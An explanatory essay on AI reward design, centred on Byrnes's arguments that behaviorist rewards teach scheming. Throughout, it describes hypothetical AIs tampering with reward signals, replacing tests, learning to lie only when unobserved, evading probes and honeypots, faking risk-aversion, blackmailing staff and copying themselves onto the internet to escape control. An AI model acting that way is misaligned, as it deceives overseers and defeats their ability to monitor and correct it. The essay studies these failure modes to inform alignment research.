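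The protection still fails if somebody else deceives the agent. Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model of the world, but argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

On Byrnes's account, the brain would have only part of this protection, because its fixed circuits also respond to direct signals. A person in a virtual-reality headset can know that there is no cliff and still flinch at the edge, and drugs work even on people who know what they are taking.

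Everitt and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a fixed reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the earlier version would then reward the opposite of what its designer intended. The agent might also seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets.

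Byrnes's Thought Assessors are one way to handle the change of code. The forecast of a sweet taste always comes out in the same place, and real tastes keep retraining it. If the cortex starts to represent cake differently, a few slices of cake will restore the link. But this repair works only if the training signal is accurate. Otherwise, the same process will train the assessor to predict the false signal, which is how the display gained value over eight exposures.

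### Persuading or editing the judge

An agent can also influence its assessors without tampering with its sensors. Its Thought Generator searches for thoughts the assessors will rate highly, and Byrnes points out that this is also a search for ways to distort the ratings. The generator and the assessors work partly against each other, although they are parts of the same brain.

In people, this looks like motivated reasoning. One of Byrnes's readers described choosing between a ski trip and a weekend at home. Someone leaning towards skiing starts to think of the warm house as boring and the cold slope as a chance to build character, until the choice seems obvious. The assessors' score for the same weekend changes because different concepts are active. The reader noted that the same ability helps people keep to their values when they are tempted.

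Byrnes suspects that evolution limited this influence, because a brain that could set its own scores at will would stop doing what helps it survive and reproduce. An AGI might face no such limit, since with access to its own software it could open the file that stores an assessor and change the numbers.

Whether an agent would want to edit its values so that it admires the display depends on how it judges the plan. If it judges the edited future by its present values, it gains nothing from the edit. The danger is greater when the agent already prefers the display and wants to prevent anyone from changing that preference.

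### Training on feedback that the agent can corrupt

If signals train the assessors, designers could try to stop the agent from corrupting those signals to its own advantage. In ordinary training from approval, a supervisor rates what the agent has just done. Suppose a robot covers the supervisor's screen with a sheet that makes everything look excellent. The robot then gets an inflated rating for covering the screen, and training makes it more likely to do so again.

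In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed a remedy called decoupled approval. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it chooses independently from its options. If hanging the sheet adds 10 to every rating, the extra 10 goes to whichever action the agent asked about. Over many trials it goes to all of them alike, so hanging the sheet gains no advantage. They tested the method in simulated three-dimensional worlds where tampering was possible, and found that it kept agents to their intended tasks. The method relies on the corruption not favouring particular questions, so a trick that raised only the rating for hanging sheets would still be rewarded.

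Everitt and colleagues thought that the agents of their time were mostly incapable of serious tampering. They mention a hypothesis that social-media algorithms already influence users' moods to get more "likes", which would be an early example if true. *Reward Function Design* describes a more direct case from a Google DeepMind study. A system earns points when its code passes a set of tests, but it can also score highly by replacing the tests.

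Chatbots based on large language models often follow the evident meaning of an instruction even when a loophole exists, though Byrnes acknowledges exceptions. He attributes this good behaviour mainly to imitation of human text, and expects good behaviour to be much less reliable in systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. If he is right, how chatbots behave now is weak evidence of how a brain-like AGI would treat its reward signal.

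### Too much learning or too little

Training an agent with reward creates what Byrnes calls a Catch-22. Reward has to shape the agent's desires, because the assessors start out random, but if learning continues until the assessors match the reward signal perfectly, they will also match its errors. The agent will then value the false display at 10 and a hacked reward signal at whatever reward the hack delivers.

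He calls the two failures "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting". In over-sculpting, training fits the agent's desires so closely to the reward function that the agent exploits the function's mistakes. For example, if human praise is part of the reward, the agent might kidnap people's families to force them to praise it. Under-sculpting leaves the agent's desires too dependent on what it happened to experience first and on how it generalizes those desires to new situations.

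Designers could stop the learning early to block the fake, but this could also block a real improvement, because the same learning rule applies to both. In the example with food and the display, a limit of seven exposures to anything new leaves the display's learned value at 7.90, so the agent keeps choosing real food. If the agent then discovers a better food, worth 9, its learned value after seven meals is 9 × (1 − 0.8⁷) ≈ 7.11, and the agent never switches. It would need ten meals to learn that the new food is better.

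Byrnes thinks a more selective rule, which blocks some updates and allows others, could help, but it would have to recognise which rewards came from tampering. Many researchers call a learned value function "aligned" with a reward function when it predicts reward accurately, but by that standard, learning to value a secret hack is an improvement, because the hack really would raise the reward signal. Byrnes says he doesn't want that update even if it makes predictions more accurate. He would judge updates by whether they bring the agent closer to what its designer intended.

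He illustrates the remaining puzzle with a supernatural being, Omega, who hates aliens. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that will put a slightly annoying speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and protect 100,000 people from HIV. Nobody will ever know, and he presses it. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his wife a small bubble tea, and he refuses to press it.

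An AGI in a laboratory might face a similar series of temptations. It breaks a small rule without getting caught, gets what it wanted and receives reward. It then breaks a larger one. Each success raises the value of breaking rules in secret, until the AGI is willing to copy itself onto the internet. Byrnes asks why his own desires don't drift in the same way when he presses Omega's button. His answer begins with the fact that pressing it has consequences for him even though nobody is watching, just as the runner's unseen short cut had consequences for her.

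## Designing rewards for AI that depend on what it is thinking

Byrnes says he would refuse to destroy a planet of aliens he will never meet, because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant. On his account, compassion gives him an immediate negative reward, as real as the one for stubbing a toe. An AGI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour gets no such negative reward when it secretly breaks a rule. In 2025, Byrnes used this contrast to argue against such "behaviorist" rewards in general, and urged researchers to look for rewards that respond to an AI's thoughts.

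### How punishing lies could teach concealment

*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that such rewards will eventually produce an AI that pretends to be cooperative while secretly looking for opportunities to escape control or do great harm. Byrnes counts this as scheming even if the AI never finds an opportunity. He is mainly concerned with brain-like AGI, but thinks the argument applies equally to future language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

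Byrnes argues that a programmer may intend to punish lying, but a behaviorist reward can punish only the lies that someone or something notices, so "punish lying" and "punish getting caught lying" are the same piece of code. No detector will notice every lie, and an AI cannot learn to follow a rule without sometimes breaking it, so some of its lies will succeed. A capable learner will find that getting caught always brings punishment but lying only sometimes does, and will learn to avoid getting caught. He expects this preference to spread from small deceptions to enormous ones.

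Here is an invented numerical example of the middle steps. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for a lie that nobody notices and −5 for one that its supervisors catch. It learns by the credit-assignment rule given earlier, using two concepts, "lying" and "getting caught". At first it lies clumsily and its supervisors catch every lie. The two concepts always occur together, so each ends up with a value of −2.5, and even an undetectable lie seems bad to the AI. Each later lie that goes unnoticed brings a reward of 1 and raises the value of lying. At a learning rate of 0.1, that value becomes positive after 12 unnoticed lies in a row, and the AI then dislikes only getting caught.

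One objection is that an AI that disliked lying would not tell those 12 lies on purpose. Byrnes answers that there is no clear line between honesty and dishonesty. An AI rewarded for saying what it believes will sooner or later say something it is only 95 per cent sure of, get the same reward, and then try 90 per cent. There is also no clear line between flattery and manipulation, or between failing to mention a minor problem and covering it up. After a reader's criticism, Byrnes conceded that the lack of a clear line is not a decisive argument.

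Byrnes's example of an enormous deception is an AI in a laboratory that wants to copy itself secretly onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. Such a "friend on the outside" would help with almost any goal. The copy could hire ghostwriters if the AI wanted to write a great scientific paper, or blackmail the staff if it wanted reward. Byrnes admits that the argument is not airtight, since learning algorithms often miss effective strategies.

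He also claims only that the AI would want to escape if it were sure of getting away with it, not that it would get the chance. He compares the AI to a small boy who enjoys being high up on a play structure and says he would like to go to outer space. The boy's parents can easily keep him out of space, but to keep him from wanting to go, they would have had to stop him from ever enjoying being high up.

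### The prisoner and the open door

Developers can set traps, known as honeypots, in which an AI seems to have a chance to misbehave unseen, and punish it if it misbehaves. Byrnes agrees that traps could deter an AI that cannot tell them from real opportunities, but denies that they would stop it from wanting to misbehave.

In December 2025 Byrnes added an example about a man who tries several times to escape from prison and is harshly punished each time. Later, a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that will not send them back. Byrnes thinks the man would obviously get on the bus, because his failures taught him which attempts fail, not that freedom is bad. If punishment had removed his desire to escape, he would sit in the empty prison and wait for the police. Likewise, someone who buys a bad scone learns to choose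 scones more carefully but still likes good ones.

The example shows that punishment can leave a desire intact, but the prisoner wanted freedom long before his first attempt. The AI in Byrnes's argument comes to like secret rule-breaking during training, so traps might stop that from happening if they began early enough. They would have to prevent anything like the run of 12 successful lies, so their success would still depend on how good detection can be.

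### Objections and replies

An AI might learn "don't lie" rather than "don't lie unless nobody will find out", because learning systems often favour simple rules. Byrnes replies that simplicity decides between rules only when there is no evidence, and this AI has seen lies succeed. A program like MuZero, he notes, can learn to avoid the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue. But a ghost's colour is visible on the screen, whereas an AI has to predict whether its supervisors will catch a lie. With the rewards used above, a lie is worth telling only if the chance of detection is below one in six. An AI that predicts detection badly might therefore earn more reward by never lying, though this protection would weaken as its predictions improved.

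Another hope is that the overseers will improve along with the AI. Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about training with a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent". Byrnes takes this to mean something like using AI assistants to check the agent's work. He grants that assistants of similar ability might stop the agent from sliding far into deception, but argues that they would still miss some violations and might be scheming too.

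One commenter answered that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and accused Byrnes of treating hostile AI as flawless and helpful AI as full of weaknesses. To keep the assistants themselves loyal, the commenter suggested, developers could start with an honest human overseer and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted the objection as valid and revised his passage, though he rejects the plan for other reasons.

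Developers also reward an AI for what it did over a limited period, so seizing power should appeal to it only if the benefits arrive within that period. A commenter thought this made scheming possible but not certain. Byrnes replied that a planner's ambitions can extend far beyond its training, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the period over which developers reward an AI to grow to a year or even ten, because much valuable work depends on long memory.

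If the reward comes from a model trained on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, enough examples might teach the model to recognise new kinds of deception. Byrnes, however, expects a capable agent to find cases where the reward model fails. Penalising unfamiliar plans would help, but it would also block new ideas. One commenter suggested basing the penalty on the reward model's uncertainty, for instance by subtracting five standard deviations from its estimate. A plan with an estimated reward of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 would score −2. If a cautious trial reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, the plan would score 5.5 and the agent could go ahead. This protects against plans with highly uncertain reward estimates, but the reward model might wrongly give a skilful deception a high estimate with a low standard deviation.

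A final objection is that developers already train chatbots on human ratings without apparently giving them a desire to launch coups. Byrnes replies that this training adds little to what the chatbots can do, and that developers limit how much it can change them. Without that limit, he expects the chatbots would produce harmless nonsense, such as repeating the word "bean". He argues that a brain-like AGI would get its abilities from reinforcement learning, so limiting the learning would make it useless. He is more worried about models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These models had often lied and cheated. In July 2025 he thought they were probably not yet scheming in the way he fears, but might do so if companies took the training much further. His reply makes the argument harder to test, because it depends on how future AI will learn.

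A behaviorist reward by definition misses undetected lies, and few people expect perfect detection. But nobody has shown that a brain-like learner would separate lying from getting caught before it had given up lying, or that a liking for small secret violations would grow into a desire for power. Researchers could study the learning on a small scale. A commenter proposed training simple agents in situations that contain information they should not use, such as a coding task where the agent sometimes sees the tests it has to pass. Researchers could then compare how quickly different reward functions lead to cheating.

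### Letting the reward read the thought

Byrnes would like to give an AGI drives modelled on human compassion and the desire for approval. On his account, the thought of another person is enough to trigger these drives in people. A predictor in an AGI could learn from real encounters to forecast a supervisor's displeasure. The AGI would then find the thought of lying to her unpleasant, even if the lie were certain to succeed.

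To continue the numerical example, let q be the predictor's output, from 0 to 1, and let the reward for an undetected lie be 1 − 5q. If q = 0.6, the reward is −2, so getting away with lies would train this AI to dislike lying, whereas it trained the first AI to like it.

Upstream generalisation explains the predictor's response to a secret lie, just as it explains why the spider under the bed stays frightening. *Reward Function Design* contrasts this with downstream generalisation, which affects only learned values. An agent punished for one lie may at first assign a low value to similar lies, but the reward from lies that succeed will correct that value.

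The punishment lasts only if successful lies do not retrain the predictor. Byrnes would therefore let the predictor learn only in certain circumstances. He thinks the human predictor for other people is similar, learning when someone is present but not when they are only imagined. He uses this to explain his sympathy for distant aliens that might have no faces and talk by gurgling. He thinks it also partly explains why most people do not gradually learn to cheat their absent friends.

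Byrnes also wants to copy approval's focus on the present. Pride rewards a person for what they are doing and thinking now, so it does not directly encourage long-range plotting, although the wish to impress a friend tomorrow still could. Byrnes has sketched an AGI that judges each plan partly by how many paperclips it will eventually produce and partly by whether humans will remain in control throughout the plan. An AGI that cared only about whether humans ended up in control could take power now and hand it back later.

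Reading an AGI's predictors is a limited way to find out what it is thinking. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because it covers only a preset list of questions. For example, engineers could use the value function of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, to see its estimated chance of winning, but not to learn its plan. They could also train a classifier for another AI to tell from its internal activity whether it is thinking about blueberries, using a simple blueberry detector on the same camera view to supply the correct answers. Real interpretability would mean understanding what the whole system is doing and why. A predictor of displeasure might respond to a planned lie but not to a plan to copy the AGI onto the internet, unless that plan resembled something that had displeased people before.

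### Keeping beliefs out of the reward's reach

Training an AI to score well on a measure of its internal activity can make the measure less reliable, because the training may change what the measure detects without removing the unwanted behaviour. In February 2026, Byrnes accepted this as a strong objection to using such measures as rewards for language models. But *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues that a brain-like design would avoid the most obvious form of the problem.

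In that design, beliefs and desires are in separate parts of the system. Errors in predicting the world train the beliefs, while reward trains the desires. The predictor of displeasure takes the AGI's beliefs as input. Punishment can make the AGI dislike the idea of lying, but it cannot directly change how the AGI represents a lie.

Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) describes what happens without this separation. Ned is camping when he hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Suppose the fright altered every connection in his brain to make such an experience less likely. He would be less keen on camping, which is reasonable, but also less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognise a spider when he saw one.

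A week after publishing the 2026 article, Byrnes added that the separation does not solve the whole problem, because reward can still favour an undetectable plan that arises by chance, even though it cannot directly create one. Suppose an AGI already knows two ways to deceive people, and the predictor detects only one. If the AGI happens to try the other, it will be rewarded and do it again.

Language models have no clear division between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested letting the reward change only the parameters responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such parameters might not exist.

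### Experiments with language models

Researchers have recently started to use the internal activity of language models as a source of reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Because checking every claim with a stronger model and a web search is expensive, they did so only for a set of examples, then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the results.

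The model being trained, Gemma-3-12B-IT, wrote long factual answers. One probe located the individual claims and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model kept, retracted or corrected it. Further probes then scored whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error, and this score was a large part of the reward.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of its answer more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. Goodfire, the developer, reports in its summary *Features as Rewards* that inserting corrections reduced hallucinations by about 25 points even without the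 reward training. The trained model made almost exactly as many claims per answer as before, so the improvement did not come simply from making fewer claims.

The researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, to keep the trained model from learning to fool the probes. The reward therefore depended on what the trained model wrote, not on its internal activity. This reward is behaviorist by Byrnes's definition, so the experiment is only weak evidence about rewarding an agent's thoughts.

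Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use internal features to correct an existing reward:

r′ = r − λs

The term s measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. If λ = 0.5, the reward for a flattering answer with r = 0.9 and s = 0.8 falls to 0.5, below that for a plain answer with r = 0.7 and s = 0. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in Llama-3.1-8B by altering 5 per cent of its training examples. Correcting the reward substantially reduced the traits. But the training used a fixed set of paired answers, so the experiment did not test an agent that could search for ways around the measure.

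A reward that uses the model's own confidence is closer to Byrnes's definition, because two models can write the same answer with different confidence and so get different rewards. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model answers each question several times, and its confidence in each answer is the only reward. Training encourages answers that score above the group's average. If four answers have confidence scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, training encourages the last one, whether or not it is correct.

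Confidence is a reasonable guide at first, since models are often less confident about unfamiliar problems. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which this kind of reward initially improved reasoning about as much as rewards for verified answers, then reduced performance to below its starting level. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that continued training on average confidence can raise confidence while reducing accuracy. They got better results by comparing the pattern of confidence across answers and leaving out unreliable comparisons.

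Byrnes's model would have the same weakness if its fixed circuits always deferred to the valence guess. Adding outside feedback may help. A forum post, *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, reports training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a reward that combined internal features with a reward for correct answers. The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 64 to 83 per cent.

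*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a less encouraging result from a robot experiment. Some internal features seemed to be associated with success, but when the researchers selected actions that scored much higher on those features, the robot did not succeed more often. This can happen when a feature accompanies success without causing it.

### Why the proposal might fail

A predictor that works on ordinary lies could still miss a new kind of deception that resembles nothing in its training. In the formula 1 − 5q, a secret lie becomes rewarding when q falls below 0.2, and an AGI that searched for rewarding plans would tend to find such lies. One commenter argued that Byrnes's case against behaviorist rewards therefore applies to any imperfect reward, including one that depends on thoughts. The AGI might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity as well as the outward ones.

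Byrnes partly agreed and gave curiosity as an example of a non-behaviorist reward that he thinks makes alignment harder. A reward is therefore not safe just because it depends on what the AI is thinking.

Human social drives are not a reassuring model either. Byrnes says they look reliably kind in theory but are much less so in practice, and under the social rule he proposes, a rival's distress is pleasant. He also thinks people can learn to avoid triggering their innate reactions. He conjectures that many autistic adults find these reactions overwhelming and learned from childhood to direct their attention in ways that prevent them, while still understanding when someone is angry. If he is right, a person can have accurate beliefs that no longer trigger the innate response, and the same could happen in an AGI.

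The strength of each drive would also matter. Byrnes expects designers to need trial and error to set it, since people suffer when almost any drive is extreme. But tests might not reveal how the AGI would behave in the wider world. For example, it might turn out to feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

Nobody has written a specification for such a reward. A programmer would have to turn a description such as "care about people" into code that works on a world-model whose concepts the AI has not learned yet. Byrnes's predictors might connect the code to those concepts, but he does not know which innate signals to include or exactly how to combine them. He thinks the approach is worth studying but may not be viable at all.

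### Reward design as a field, and the opposing plan

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can produce a completely different agent. If AlphaZero gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, it learns to win, but if a programmer swaps the signs, it learns to lose just as skilfully. Byrnes thinks neuroscientists interested in AI neglect reward design too, because they mostly study how the brain learns from reward and not how the hypothalamus and brainstem compute it. He wants reinforcement learning researchers and these neuroscientists to work together in the new field to find a reward that would make an AGI care about human welfare, or to show that none exists.

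Some proposals for this field would not read thoughts at all. One commenter recommended making an AI averse to risk, so that a modest guaranteed payment appeals to it more than a gamble on taking over the world. The standard formula for the worth of an amount w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

With α = 1, a certain payment of 2 is worth about 0.86. Unlimited wealth is worth 1, so the AI would prefer the payment unless a takeover had more than an 86 per cent chance of success. The commenter argued that developers would not need to know what else the AI wanted. Developers would still need to know that training had made it averse to risk. An AI that was only pretending to be risk-averse could choose the safe payment whenever they were watching.

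David Silver and Richard Sutton's 2025 essay on the "Era of Experience" takes the opposite approach to Byrnes's, although all three expect reinforcement learning agents to return to the centre of AI research. Byrnes places the essay in the tradition of rewarding an agent for the outcome its designers want, such as a high score or a won race, regardless of why it acts. He calls the essay's analysis of reward functions "cursory and flawed", but he credits Silver and Sutton with having a proposal when most researchers have none.

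The disagreement dates from 2021, when Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in "Reward Is Enough" that maximising reward could produce abilities such as perception and language. Byrnes replied with the example of a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that chooses between practising and looking for food should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. A single reward signal cannot do both, so birds have separate ones. Byrnes suggested that an AGI designing a solar panel might similarly need a separate reward for what it tells its supervisors, based on clear and honest communication rather than the panel's success.

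Outcome rewards have the connection to the world that confidence rewards lack, and Byrnes's own formula includes direct signals. Developers can also watch what the agent does and change its outcome reward when it misbehaves. Byrnes accepts that this has worked for reinforcement learning research so far. He expects it to keep working, and making money, until an agent becomes capable enough to hide its misbehaviour from the developers.
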